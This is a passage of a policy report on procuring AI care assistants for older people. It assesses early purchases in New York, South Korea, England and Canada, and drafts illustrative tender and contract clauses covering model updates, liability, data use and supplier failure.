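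Equipment payers can often accept limited evidence because it is easy to see whether the equipment works. A therapist can watch someone try a rising seat for an afternoon and see whether they reach the bed. An afternoon with an AI companion shows whether the person likes it, but not whether they will be less lonely in six months or whether the companion will give dangerous advice once in 5,000 conversations.

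Payers also do little monitoring of their own. Their records of claims, replacements and some repairs would reveal a wheelchair motor that keeps burning out, but not a note-taking tool that leaves out more of women's illnesses than men's. Equipment coverage suits such tools poorly in any case, because it starts from one person's need and the tool's user is a social worker.

Funding rules designed for equipment are awkward to apply to subscriptions. Until the law changed in 2015, Medicare rented speech devices for 13 months, after which the patient owned them. If Medicare paid for a companion robot this way, the patient would own it after 13 months but still have to pay the supplier $480 a year, at ElliQ's lowest private price, to keep it working.

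Upgrades raise a question of fairness. Medicare pays for a standard manual wheelchair. After its contractors changed their billing rules in 2016, people who wanted a lighter titanium or carbon-fibre one had to pay the full price upfront and claim money back later. Roll Call's *Bill easing seniors’ wheelchair upgrade costs clears Senate* (2026) reports that Congress has passed a bill under which they would pay only the difference. The bill costs Medicare nothing, and no member of Congress opposed it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat who supported it, still worried that it would help only those who could afford the difference.

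The same arrangement would be harder to defend for an AI care assistant. A payer could fund a basic companion and let users pay extra for a better language model. Few people would object if the better model only made conversation more enjoyable, but if it also recognised more emergencies, users who couldn't afford it would be less safe. The payer should therefore set the safety standard for the basic version and let people pay extra only for comfort.

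An equipment payer funding AI care assistants could define the function it is buying, as Medicare did with seat elevation, and pay monthly, as Japan does. It could also approve each person's use for six months at first, as Germany does with DiPA. It would still need someone else to test the product and its updates, because it is better at assessing the person who will use it. The table shows how assessing the person differs from what regulators and HTA bodies do.

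| | Device regulation | HTA | Equipment coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the product safe, and does it perform as the manufacturer states? | Is it better than present care, and worth the cost? | Is it a type of product the payer may fund, and does this person need it? |
| Main evidence | Technical tests and clinical data; for many low-risk devices, the manufacturer's own declaration | Studies comparing it with other care, and an economic model | A professional's assessment of the person; often limited research on the product |
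| Response to a changed product | New review of major changes, unless the regulator has approved them in advance | Reassessment, if somebody notices the change and asks for it | Often none for an update; a decision on a new function can take years |
| Response to a changed person | None, unless the intended users change | None for individuals | A new assessment, adjustment or replacement |
| What it can easily miss | Products with no medical purpose | Effects of later versions | Gradual or hidden failures of the software |

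## Learning from early purchases in long-term care

Some public bodies bought AI care assistants while regulators, HTA bodies and equipment payers were still working out how to judge them. These early purchases show how the products work within real budgets, with busy staff and with people who unplug devices at night. The published results need careful reading because many come from buyers or suppliers with an interest in favourable findings.

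### New York's companion robots

In May 2022, two months after ElliQ went on sale, the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) announced that it would offer the robot free to more than 800 older people. According to Robotics 24/7's *ElliQ Companion Robot From Intuition Robotics Is Part of New York State*, that year's state budget included $700,000 for ElliQ, and money for robotic pets and shared rides. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reported a cost of $1.4 million over two years.

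The agency planned to place 834 robots, at about $1,680 each. Fry's *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (2023) gives the price for a private customer as $250 plus $30 a month, or about $970 over two years. The state's figure may include installation and training for local staff. Even so, a buyer of 834 devices would normally hope to pay less per device than a private customer.

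Distribution was also slow. By September 2023, 16 months after the announcement, just over 300 people had a robot. If the agency had spent only the first year's $700,000 by then, each robot in use had cost about $2,300.

The agency had little published evidence when it made its choice. Intuition Robotics had tested ElliQ with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019 but did not publish the results in an academic journal, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). Local case managers chose who would get a robot. In Dutchess County, they excluded people with dementia and asked candidates questions such as how often they felt that nobody really knew them well.

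Greg Olsen, the agency's acting director, defended the purchase to Fry by saying that he couldn't instantly produce a visitor for everyone who needed one. That is fair, since the realistic alternative for many of these people was no company at all. Olsen also told WAMC that ElliQ was cost-effective, and cited the nearly $7 billion a year that social isolation costs Medicare. But that figure doesn't show that ElliQ reduces isolation or what Medicare spends on it. Much of any Medicare saving would also go to the federal government rather than to the state that bought the robots.

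Some users valued the robot. Dorothy Elicati, 84, told Fry that she had become very depressed after her husband died and that ElliQ gave her somebody to talk to. When she fell in her TV room, the robot responded to her call by dialling her neighbour and then her daughter.

### What the 95% figure means

In August 2023, NYSOFA (2023) and Intuition Robotics announced that they would continue the programme and that it had shown a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure has since been widely repeated in two versions. WAMC reported that loneliness had fallen by 95%, while Fry wrote that 95% of users had reported a reduction.

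The share of users who become less lonely doesn't show how much loneliness has fallen. Suppose 100 people score an average of 50 on a loneliness scale, and 95 of them improve by one point while the other five stay the same. Then 95% of users are less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by less than 2%.

The figure comes from 107 New Yorkers who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days. The results therefore leave out anyone who sent the robot back within a month, the people it was least likely to have helped. Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, report that the robot itself presented the short, seven-question questionnaire. A lonely person may not want to give a poor rating to the companion asking for it.

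A larger survey by the company shows how much non-response can matter. The company approached 278 users in several American and Canadian programmes, and 173 replied. Of those, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The people who replied had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 others felt less lonely, the share among all 278 users would be 50%. The true share is probably between 50% and 80%, but the survey isn't enough to determine where.

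Even with a full response, the survey would have lacked a control group. Elicati got her robot about six months after her husband's death, and in a survey of robot owners, any improvement that came with time alone would look like an effect of the robot. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials.

A pilot in two rural counties of Washington State also produced a figure of 95% for reduced loneliness. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, only 43% of participants said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot's presence and its links to family, friends and services. Both figures can be true because the questions differ, but a buyer who saw only the first would get a much more favorable impression. Participants used the robot about 60 times a day but completed only about 275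 health and wellness activities a year, fewer than one a day.

New York could have learned far more for little extra money. Case managers who already asked people about loneliness before giving them a robot could have asked the same questions six months later, including of those who had stopped using it. The 500 or so robots that had not yet been given out in September 2023 would have been enough for a waiting-list trial. The agency was also familiar with standard measures. *New York Program Slashes Social Isolation for Seniors* (Cox, 2025) reports that the agency used a recognised three-question loneliness scale to survey 2,262 residents for a programme that supports older people in their own neighbourhoods.

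A loneliness question alone would still not show whether users were going out and seeing people more or less often. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a complex for older people, told WAMC that she had skipped bingo night to stay in and talk to ElliQ, and that she was less interested in going outside. The survey would probably count her as a success. Another user, Rosemary Uzzo, had found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and hoped to organise gatherings with them. The programme needed to count outings and visits to learn which reaction was more common.

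### The robot that New York bought no longer exists

Broadbent and colleagues report that the company updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks. The people in the larger survey had been registered for over nine months on average, so a typical respondent had used about ten versions before answering. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* adds that it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary.

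Most of these updates were probably minor, but together they have changed what the product is for. In 2024, Broadbent and colleagues described ElliQ as a consumer device not intended to detect, diagnose or treat medical conditions. By 2026, Fierce Healthcare described a "health agent" that estimates how well people manage daily tasks, assesses their risk of falling, and alerts clinicians to changes that suggest someone should be examined. A 2023 survey about companionship provides no evidence on whether those alerts are accurate. The new features could also make ElliQ a medical device, depending on what the company claims about them.

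Public funding for ElliQ has grown along with the product. New York was still offering it free in March 2026, though only in English and only to people with stable Wi-Fi, according to Hoodline (2026). Local numbers can be small; Broome County had 26 users in 2025. In March 2026 Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, announced that Washington State had created a billing code that lets people in two Medicaid long-term care programmes receive the robot, with no limit on numbers. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, credits the pilot with persuading state leaders.

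Independent research has lagged, but it is now under way. In October 2026, UTMB, a university medical centre in Texas, was recruiting people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks (UTMB, 2026). Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, said that if the robot doesn't fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too". Yet UTMB's announcement also repeats the company's 95% figure, more than three years after the original press release, and says the figure demonstrates the robot's effectiveness.

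### Calls and dolls in South Korea

South Korean municipalities have used two different kinds of assistant for isolated older people. CareCall, from the internet company Naver, phones people and chats with them using a large language model, and staff monitor the calls. Hyodol is a talking doll that looks like a small child.

Eunkyung Jo and colleagues studied CareCall in a 2023 paper at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They observed focus groups and interviewed users, call monitors and developers, 34 people in all. The calls gave staff a fuller picture of each person and took over some of their work, and users said they felt less lonely. Users, monitors and developers also expected different things from the service. Interviews can reveal such mismatches, but they can't show how much loneliness fell or whether calls from volunteers would have reduced it as much.

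Naver then gave CareCall a long-term memory so that it could refer to what a person had said in earlier calls. For a second paper, in 2024, Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 calls and interviewed nine users. With the memory, people disclosed more about their health, and the calls felt more familiar. The memory worked less well for chronic illness. Asking whether last week's cold has cleared up is friendly, but someone asked about their arthritis every week can only give the same answer. The memory also raised privacy concerns.

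This update changed a public service. A municipality had arranged a routine check-in call, but the updated call prompted people to share more health information and kept it. That could help staff spot problems sooner, but it also gave them more to follow up, and people who had agreed to the original call might not have agreed to the change.

Measured loneliness and depression both fell among Hyodol users, but *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that neither reduction was statistically significant, so the doll may help a little or not at all. This result looks much less impressive than New York's 95%, but it is more useful to a buyer because somebody measured the change and checked whether chance could explain it.

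### Saving paperwork in English councils

Councils in England have mostly bought AI to help their staff. The best-known result comes from Swindon, where a pilot in adult social care cut administrative time by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English.

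The announcement doesn't give the price, the number of assessments or how Swindon measured the time. A fall from 4 hours to 1.5 is a 62.5% cut, so the headline figure of 63% may refer only to writing up assessments. If so, it would be wrong to expect the same cut in a social worker's other paperwork, such as arranging services or checking invoices.

The shorter conversation matters because an assessment is part of the care, and it is how a social worker finds out what someone needs. Some of the lost hour may previously have been spent typing or repeating questions, but a person who takes 40 minutes to mention that they can no longer get into the bath would now leave before saying it. The department presents the tool as a way to give people more of the social worker's time, yet in the one meeting for which it provides figures, people got an hour less. Swindon's result could still be an improvement,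 but to establish that, the council would have to compare the needs recorded in long and short assessments and check how many people came back soon afterwards asking for more help.

Peterborough instead developed its own assistant, Hey Geraldine, which answers staff's frequent questions about equipment and adaptations using the knowledge of one experienced occupational therapist. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, it has answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time. At the £50 an hour used earlier for nurses' time, those 300 hours are worth £15,000. That figure should be compared with the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

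Hey Geraldine addresses a narrow problem that its users can describe, which makes it easier to judge than most assistants. But the number of questions it receives shows only that people use it. Peterborough could have the therapist mark 100 of the assistant's answers, which would take a few days at most. Somebody also has to update it when products or rules change, since advice from 2024 may be wrong by 2027.

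Neither set of figures measures accuracy, the main worry with note-taking tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has drawn attention to transcription errors in social work, and Rickman's study shows that a summary with no errors can still leave out an illness. Social workers save the most time when they approve drafts without reading them properly, which can also make records less accurate.

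The Swindon and Peterborough figures appeared on 20 November 2026 in a press release for the first national guidance on AI across children's and adult social care. The guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The figures are meant to encourage other councils, so it is especially unfortunate that those councils can't tell from them what to expect.

### Home sensors that didn't deliver

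The most candid account of an early purchase is *New and emerging technology for adult social care* (Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues, 2022), funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). It examines a home sensor system under the pseudonym IndependencePlus. The sensors tracked activities such as using the kettle and fridge, and the software learned each person's routine. If a woman who normally had five cups of tea by mid-afternoon had had only one, the system could text her daughter.

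The researchers interviewed 20 people at two councils and a care provider, and held three more interviews with technology companies and regulators. They could not recruit anyone who had lived with the sensors. None of the three sites had a systematic way to compare products when choosing what to buy. Managers felt pressure from national bodies to use technology, relied on word of mouth and showcase events, and often lacked the expertise to question suppliers. A persuasive sales pitch influenced the purchase at all three sites.

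People at the same site wanted the sensors for different purposes, such as preventing crises, improving assessments, reassuring families and saving money. One council bought many kits and then looked for people to use them. The number of suitable homes kept shrinking. The sensors couldn't tell one person from another in a shared kitchen. Some people with dementia removed them, and many people over 85 switched off the hub at bedtime, as they did with other appliances. The system counted "steps", which offended wheelchair users.

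The basic fault was that the sensors did not produce continuous data for long enough to establish a routine, so the software had no reliable baseline for spotting changes. Only the supplier could install the equipment, and nobody could reuse it in another home. Staff also found the volume of data overwhelming.

Some results were good. Data from one person's home showed that they could make their own breakfast, so staff stopped making it. A bed sensor detected another person's seizures at night, and one site reported needing fewer hours of direct care. These are individual examples, mostly from managers, and most participants thought the sensors were too unstable for such benefits to reach many people.

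The product also changed during the pilots. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the supplier replaced the alerts about behaviour with alerts about heart rate, blood oxygen and temperature. Managers who had bought a system to detect when someone stopped using the fridge now received health readings that care staff were not trained to interpret. This made the original aims even harder to meet. It also made the pilots harder to evaluate, because the early and late results were for different services.

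The first five sites the researchers approached had all stopped using IndependencePlus. The pandemic was one reason, but Glasby and colleagues think sites might have given up anyway.

### A partnership that found no participants

*Innovation Procurement for a Patient and Caregiver Support Solution in the Home* describes a more careful procedure, used by a Canadian home care organisation that wanted a digital product to support both older people receiving care at home and their caregivers. The organisation chose an innovation partnership, in which a buyer describes a need and works with a supplier on a solution instead of ordering a finished product. Suppliers offered a mixture of existing products and new ideas, which the organisation found hard to compare. It bought an existing product, tested it in a laboratory and planned a trial in people's homes, but failed to recruit older people for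 the trial.

The case study's main lessons are to involve older people early and to be clearer about what each partner expects. The buyer was right to begin with a need and to test the product before anyone depended on it. But a laboratory test can show only that a product works, and the buyer learned too late that it couldn't find people willing to try the product.

Before choosing a supplier, the organisation could have run a much cheaper check by showing 30 typical clients a picture and short description of the product and asking whether they would try it. If one client in ten is willing, there is only about a 4% chance that all 30 will refuse, so 30 refusals would have been a strong reason to stop. Some people who say yes will change their minds when the product arrives, so the check is better at ruling products out than at predicting demand.

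### Whether to begin with the problem or the product

The people Lacey consulted for *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (2026) consistently preferred that councils describe the problem and the result they want, and then ask what would achieve that result, rather than buy a tool because it looks innovative or because another council has it. Lacey wrote the briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a British organisation that promotes good practice.

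The briefing states that it is not formal research. It draws on four conversations with suppliers, two with other organisations in the sector, and one session in August 2026 attended by 54 people. Suppliers also gain from tenders that state only an outcome, since these leave them free to offer whatever they sell. Still, the advice fits what happened with the sensors. One manager told Glasby and colleagues that the mistake had been to start with "this shiny bit of kit" and try to fit it in somewhere. The same manager thought that an automatic medicine dispenser might free about 500 hours of care a week if the priority was to save staff time, so a council that began with that problem might never have looked at sensors.

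The other purchases are harder to classify. New York had a clear aim, reducing loneliness, but put one product in its budget without deciding how it would recognise failure. Peterborough seems to have come closest to starting with a specific problem. The Canadian organisation began with a need but failed because it defined that need without enough help from the people who had it. Even when a buyer begins with an outcome, someone has to collect information that could show the purchase isn't working.

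| Purchase | What people measured | Failure this could reveal | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ, New York | Use, and the opinions of people who kept the robot | A robot that nobody talks to | No real effect on loneliness; fewer outings |
| CareCall, South Korea | Interviews and call records | Awkward or unwelcome calls | No real effect on loneliness |
| Hyodol, South Korea | Loneliness and depression | The lack of a large benefit | A small benefit or harm |
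| Note-taking tool, Swindon | Staff time | A tool that slows staff down | Needs missing from assessments |
| Hey Geraldine, Peterborough | Questions answered and time saved | A tool that nobody uses | Wrong advice |
| Home sensors, England | Researchers' interviews, mostly after the pilots | Unreliable equipment and confused staff | Whether reliable sensors would have helped |
| Home care product, Canada | Recruitment for a home trial | A product that people won't try | Whether it helps those who do |

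Staff time dominates the English figures partly because it is easy to count. Lacey reports that councils find it much harder to demonstrate effects on wellbeing, fairness or independence. This biases purchasing towards tools with measurable savings, which look better in a business case than tools whose benefits are just as real but harder to quantify.

### The case for quick pilots

Public bodies have good reasons to keep running small pilots rather than wait for proper trials. One site told Glasby and colleagues that it didn't know what it was looking for but expected to recognise it, and buyers of a new technology are often in that position. Nobody would have guessed from a brochure, for example, how many people over 85 switch everything off at night. Glasby and colleagues criticise the lack of structure at their three sites but still want services to have room to experiment without knowing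 the outcome in advance.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The product may have changed by the time a long trial ends, and Lacey notes that staff who can't get an approved AI tool may use an unapproved one. Failed pilots can be worthwhile too. The sites that gave up on IndependencePlus did so before they depended on it, which is far better than finding the same faults after installing it in several thousand homes.

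The critics have a point about how organisations run pilots. Some care staff felt that the sensor pilots had wasted their time, and they will be harder to persuade when a better product comes along. Suppliers told Lacey that they discourage long pilots without clear objectives and prefer short tests with a defined outcome and an agreed way to evaluate it. They also, understandably, want a route to wider use, but a pilot is a poor test if everyone expects it to lead to a bigger contract.

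A short pilot works best when it tests something that can be settled in the time available. For the sensors, a council could have put ten kits in ordinary homes for six weeks and agreed beforehand to stop unless at least nine of them sent usable data every day. That would probably have exposed the main fault before the council bought in bulk. A six-week pilot of ten companions would show whether people can set them up and want to keep them, but reliably measuring their effect on loneliness requires a trial with far more people. If New York had used its first 100 robots to test practicalities and the next several hundred in a randomised trial, it could have rolled them out just as fast and would now know whether they work.

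A council that searches for other buyers' experience will find mostly successes, because failed pilots get less publicity. Glasby and colleagues had to reassure their sites repeatedly that they could discuss what hadn't gone well, and they published the results under a false product name. New York and Swindon had good results, which were announced in press releases with the figures in the headline or near the top. The council should ask each supplier for a list of the customers who left, and telephone a few of them.

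## Writing the tender and the contract

Those calls belong in market engagement, the first stage of a purchase, when a buyer talks to suppliers and their customers before publishing a tender. A council buying companions should find out then what suppliers can promise about future versions. It can ask which company's language model each product uses, how often the supplier updated it last year, and how long an old version can run alongside a new one. If no supplier can keep an old version running for six months, a tender that requires it will get no bids, so the council needs to know before it sets the condition.

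The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* reports that council staff who buy AI need more support to question companies properly and to write contract clauses for tracking a product's actual impact.

In the EU and the UK, a buyer that substantially alters a contract after awarding it may have to run a new competition, unless the original contract clearly provided for the alteration. The tender should therefore describe the model replacements, price reviews and extra users that the council expects.

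### Choosing a route

| Route | How it works | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tender | Any supplier can bid against published requirements | It attracts companies the council has never heard of | The council may specify the wrong thing in detail |
| Framework purchase | The council buys from suppliers that a central body has already vetted, on largely fixed terms | It is quick and needs less legal work | The product may have changed since the vetting, and the terms may not let the council delay an update |
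| Innovation partnership | The buyer pays a supplier to develop something new and can then buy the result | It can fill a real gap, such as a companion in a language that no supplier offers | It takes a lot of staff time, and the product may never work |
| Small pilot | The council tries a few units for a few weeks or months | It exposes practical faults cheaply | The pilot supplier gains an advantage over its rivals |

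At the £300 a year used earlier, licences would cost £7,500 for a six-month pilot of 50 companions and £360,000 for the full three-year programme of 400. English procurement law applies in full to most council purchases of goods and services above about £208,000 including VAT, so the council can arrange the pilot quickly but can't simply extend it to everyone.

A short pilot followed by an open tender is probably best for a companion that is already on sale, as long as the council shares what it learned from the pilot with every bidder. A framework suits note-taking tools better, because several companies sell similar ones. An innovation partnership makes sense only when market engagement shows that nothing suitable exists. The EU has a formal procedure called an innovation partnership, and English buyers can design a similar staged process under the Procurement Act 2023.

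### Specification, scoring and trial

The specification should begin with the problem, for the reasons the English sensor pilots showed. It should then set minimum standards that every later version must also meet, because any list of features will go out of date sooner. For example, the companion might have to alert the call centre in at least 98 of 100 staged emergencies and give no advice on doses in any of 200 test conversations.

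The council should see each product working before it scores the bids. In the memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) asks US federal agencies to test products, where practicable, in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks. For a companion, those conditions include a flat with weak Wi-Fi and a loud television.

A weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness in a bid, because a low price can make up for it. In this invented example, each bid gets marks out of ten.

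| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 30% | 9 | 7 |
| Response to emergencies | 30% | 4 | 9 |
| Price | 40% | 10 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 7.9 | 7.2 |

Supplier A wins despite handling emergencies badly. If the council had required at least seven marks for emergencies, Supplier A would have been disqualified. Suppliers should also have to agree to give notice of model replacements in order to bid. Otherwise, a supplier could refuse and lose only a few points. The price score should include the council's own support costs, which came to half the licence fee in the earlier example.

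The contract can then begin with a trial period. The council might commit to 50 companions for three months, with the right to leave without penalty or expand to as many as 400. The council should pay for the trial, because staff find it harder to reject a supplier that has given them three months' free service. Before signing, it should check that the supplier will deliver the same version the council scored, and repeat the emergency tests if not.

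### Clauses for a product that changes

The contract first has to specify what the council is buying. A lawyer would need to adapt the model wording here and in later clauses, and the numbers are only illustrative.

> The Supplier shall deliver the version and configuration in Schedule 1, which names the dated release of the underlying model, the instructions, data sources, safeguards and permissions, and the staff who respond to alerts. This contract overrides any right in the Supplier's standard terms to change the service.

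The second sentence is necessary because standard software terms often let a supplier change the product whenever it likes. The US General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for federal contracts, took the same approach. The clause would have taken precedence over sellers' own terms on AI, according to *AI for Government* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

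The notice period can follow the four responses to change described earlier: no action, notify, retest and reassess.

> The Supplier shall log every change. It shall give the Council notice of 10 working days for a Notify change, 30 for a Retest change and 90 for a Reassess change. If the parties disagree about a change's class, the higher class applies. The Supplier may release an urgent security or safety fix at once, but shall tell the Council within one working day. The Council shall tell the Supplier before it offers the assistant to a new group or reduces other care because of it.

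Waiting six weeks to close a security hole would endanger users, so urgent fixes need an exception. The council should review the list of urgent fixes each quarter, because a supplier could label ordinary updates urgent to avoid the wait.

Notice is of little use unless the council can act on it.

> Before a Retest change, the Supplier shall give the Council or its assessor access to the new version for 20 working days. The Council may delay the release if the version fails a test in Schedule 2. If a released version fails, the Supplier shall restore, within 24 hours, the last version that passed or, if it cannot, switch off the affected feature.

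Restoring the old software may not restore the companion a user knew, because the new version may have rewritten the companion's stored memories. The supplier should save a copy of those memories before each major update. The supplier may also charge for running two versions at once, and it is fair for the council to pay this even if the delay turns out to be unnecessary.

To investigate harm, the council needs to know which version was running, and to detect unequal performance it needs results for different groups.

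> The Supplier shall record the version in use for every conversation, alert and document. Each quarter it shall give the Council coded results for comparing missed emergencies, false alarms and complaints between groups of users.

The supplier often has no good reason to hold a user's ethnicity or diagnosis. It can send results under code numbers, and the council can match them with its own records. Some groups will be too small to compare within one council, so neighbouring councils may need to pool their results. Logs needn't include everything a person says. For example, a log can include the fact that an alert reached the call centre at 3.12 a.m. but leave out the conversation before it.

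> The Supplier shall tell the Council within 24 hours of learning that the assistant may have contributed to a death, serious harm or a missed emergency, whether or not the law treats the assistant as a medical device. The Supplier shall name the version involved and preserve the records.

Device reporting rules often don't cover companions and note-taking tools, so the contract has to.

> The Supplier and its subcontractors shall use recordings, transcripts and stored memories only to provide the service. They shall not use them to train or improve any model without the consent of both the Council and the person concerned.

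The word "subcontractors" matters because a user's words usually pass through the model developer's computers. The rest has official precedents. Vought's memorandum requires federal contracts to permanently bar the use of non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let the supplier use the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, was preparing guidance for public bodies on buying AI, so British buyers should also check whether it has been published.

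Liability is harder to settle. When an AI companion wrongly tells a man that his dizziness is only tiredness, the fault may lie with the company that developed the model, the supplier that wrote the instructions, or the council that left the coordinator's post vacant.

> The Supplier is liable for the underlying model as if it had developed the model itself. The Supplier shall hold insurance covering injury resulting from the assistant's advice or its failure to raise an alarm. The Council is responsible for the follow-up that Schedule 1 assigns to it.

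Developers' standard terms usually limit what they will pay, so a supplier that accepts this clause takes on a risk it can't fully pass back to the developer. If the supplier is a small company with few assets, its insurance is worth more to the council than a promise of unlimited liability. The indemnity in the EU model clauses covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, but doesn't mention injury. New EU product liability rules count software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They may help an injured person claim against the manufacturer, but they don't cover a council's own losses.

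### When the supplier rents its model

Most suppliers can't safely promise to keep the same model for three years, because they rent the model and its developer decides when to withdraw it. A council that demands this promise will tend to favour suppliers that make promises carelessly.

It is better to fix the minimum performance and control how the supplier moves from one model to the next.

> The Supplier shall use a dated release of the underlying model and tell the Council within five working days if the developer announces that it will withdraw that release. The Supplier shall keep a tested replacement ready. If no replacement has passed the tests in Schedule 2 by the withdrawal date, the Supplier shall switch off open conversation but keep reminders and calls for help working.

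A dated release is important because developers also offer labels such as "latest", which they can switch to a new model without the supplier doing anything. Reminders and a help button can run on ordinary software, so people can keep them when the AI conversation stops. The council would then have to arrange calls from a person for users who relied on the companion for company.

The replacement has to be ready in advance because the notice period leaves little time to test it and correct failures. Suppose the developer gives 90 days' notice. The supplier takes a week to pass it on and 45 days to configure a new model, which leaves 38 days. The council's 20 working days of testing take up 28 of those, so the supplier has ten days to correct any failure. After that, the council's right to delay the update is no use, because the old model is no longer available.

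A supplier can avoid much of this problem by using an open-weight model, which it can download, run on computers it controls, and keep unchanged for as long as the contract lasts. The supplier has to pay for the computers and keep the surrounding software secure, and users may miss out on better models. Those drawbacks may be worth accepting for a note-taking tool that already works well.

### Payment and falling costs

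Payment should depend mainly on results that the council can check, such as those from the staged emergencies. Reduced loneliness is a poor basis for payment because few councils have enough users to measure it reliably after each update. A supplier paid by average loneliness would also do better by avoiding the people who are hardest to help.

> The Council owes no licence fee for any period in which the version in use falls below a minimum standard in Schedule 2.

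In the earlier example, where bad updates took six months to notice and left a net loss of £50 per user, users would spend an average of a fifth of each year with a bad version. The council would pay £60 per user in licence fees for that time, and recovering all of it would turn the loss into a net benefit of £10 per user. The clause can't replace monitoring, because it pays out only if the tests detect the fault and does nothing for the people who lost the benefit.

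The price also needs regular review. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A council that fixes its price for three years could pay far more than the supplier's costs justify.

But the licence price also covers equipment, technical support, sales and staff, whose costs don't fall as fast as the model's. If £60 of a £300 licence pays for the model, a 13-fold fall in the model's price would save about £55 per user, or £22,000 a year for 400 users. If the model costs £15, the saving would be less than £14 per user. Epoch AI's estimate is also for a fixed level of performance. A supplier that moves to each new leading model may pay as much as before, and its bill may rise if users talk for longer.

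> Each year the Supplier shall show the Council what it pays per user for the underlying model. The parties shall share any fall in this cost equally. A move to a cheaper model is a Retest change.

Much of the saving comes from switching models, so without the last sentence the price review would reward the supplier for installing a cheaper model that nobody had tested on the council's users.

### If the supplier closes

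Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie depended on remote servers and a language model, so parents had to explain to children who were fond of it that their working robot would soon stop talking. The company later released software that let owners run the robot from their own computers. Some parents could manage that, but a council could hardly expect 400 people over 70 to do it.

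A contract can't make a bankrupt company keep its servers running, so the council needs protection that doesn't depend on the supplier. For 400 users, paying monthly instead of yearly in advance would cut the amount at risk from £120,000 to £10,000 and still give a small supplier a steady income. Anyone who relies on the companion to call for help should also have an alarm from a different company.

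Some buyers ask the supplier to deposit its software with a third party, which releases it if the supplier fails. This is less useful for an AI companion than for a payroll program, because someone would still have to rent a model, run the servers and understand the code. A council should assume that the service will end and plan for that, including how it will visit or call people who have become attached to the companion.

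> If the service ends for any reason, the Supplier shall return each person's reminders, contacts and settings to the Council within 10 working days in a common file format. It shall offer each person a copy of their stored conversations and then delete all other copies except records of unresolved incidents.

The council should also ask for a monthly copy of the reminders and contacts, since staff who have just lost their jobs may not send anything within 10 working days. The user should decide whether a new companion receives the old one's memories. Some people will want to carry on where they left off, while others will prefer a companion that has no record of, for example, a quarrel with their son.

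### What official templates offer

The EU model clauses are the most complete official text to copy from. Their definition of the AI system includes new versions, so the supplier's duties continue after an update. The supplier must keep logs for the whole contract, hand them over at the end, and describe any third-party model it uses. After a "substantial modification", the supplier must reassess the system, and the buyer may carry out an extra audit besides the yearly one.

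However, the clauses define a substantial modification narrowly, as a change that the supplier did not plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. A supplier could replace a companion's language model and conclude that the change affected neither compliance nor purpose. The clauses also don't require advance notice of updates or allow the buyer to delay or reverse them, so a council would have to add those terms itself.

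Many companions would not get even this full version, because the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* compares the two article by article and finds no audit section or conformity assessment in the light version. A companion that only chats may therefore reach the council without a regulator's review and under a contract without an audit right. The council can add that right by copying the audit article from the full version.

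In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses really minor and says the official commentary is little help in fitting them into a wider contract. That would leave a buyer with no specialist lawyer to work out how the clauses interact with the rest of the agreement.

| Document | What it offers once the contract is running |
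|---|---|
| EU clauses, high-risk version | Logs, updated documents, a yearly audit, and a new assessment and further audit after a substantial modification |
| EU clauses, light version | Logs, continuing risk management and updated documents, but no audit section |
| US memorandum on buying AI | Instructions to monitor performance and avoid dependence on one supplier |
| US draft contract clause | Change management in the March 2026 version; narrower scope in the June version |
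| NHS England's registry | Local organisations remain responsible for assurance; guidance on monitoring is still to come |
| English guidance, September 2026 | Advice on response times, repair times, missed service levels and extra costs |
| English guidance, November 2026 | Principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight |

Vought's memorandum sets goals for agencies and leaves them to write the contract. It covers contracts from start to closeout, according to the Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It also applies when an agency renews a contract. This is a good rule for councils to copy, because an old contract for ordinary software may now cover a product with a language model inside. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a state ageing office buying companions would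 have to adopt it voluntarily.

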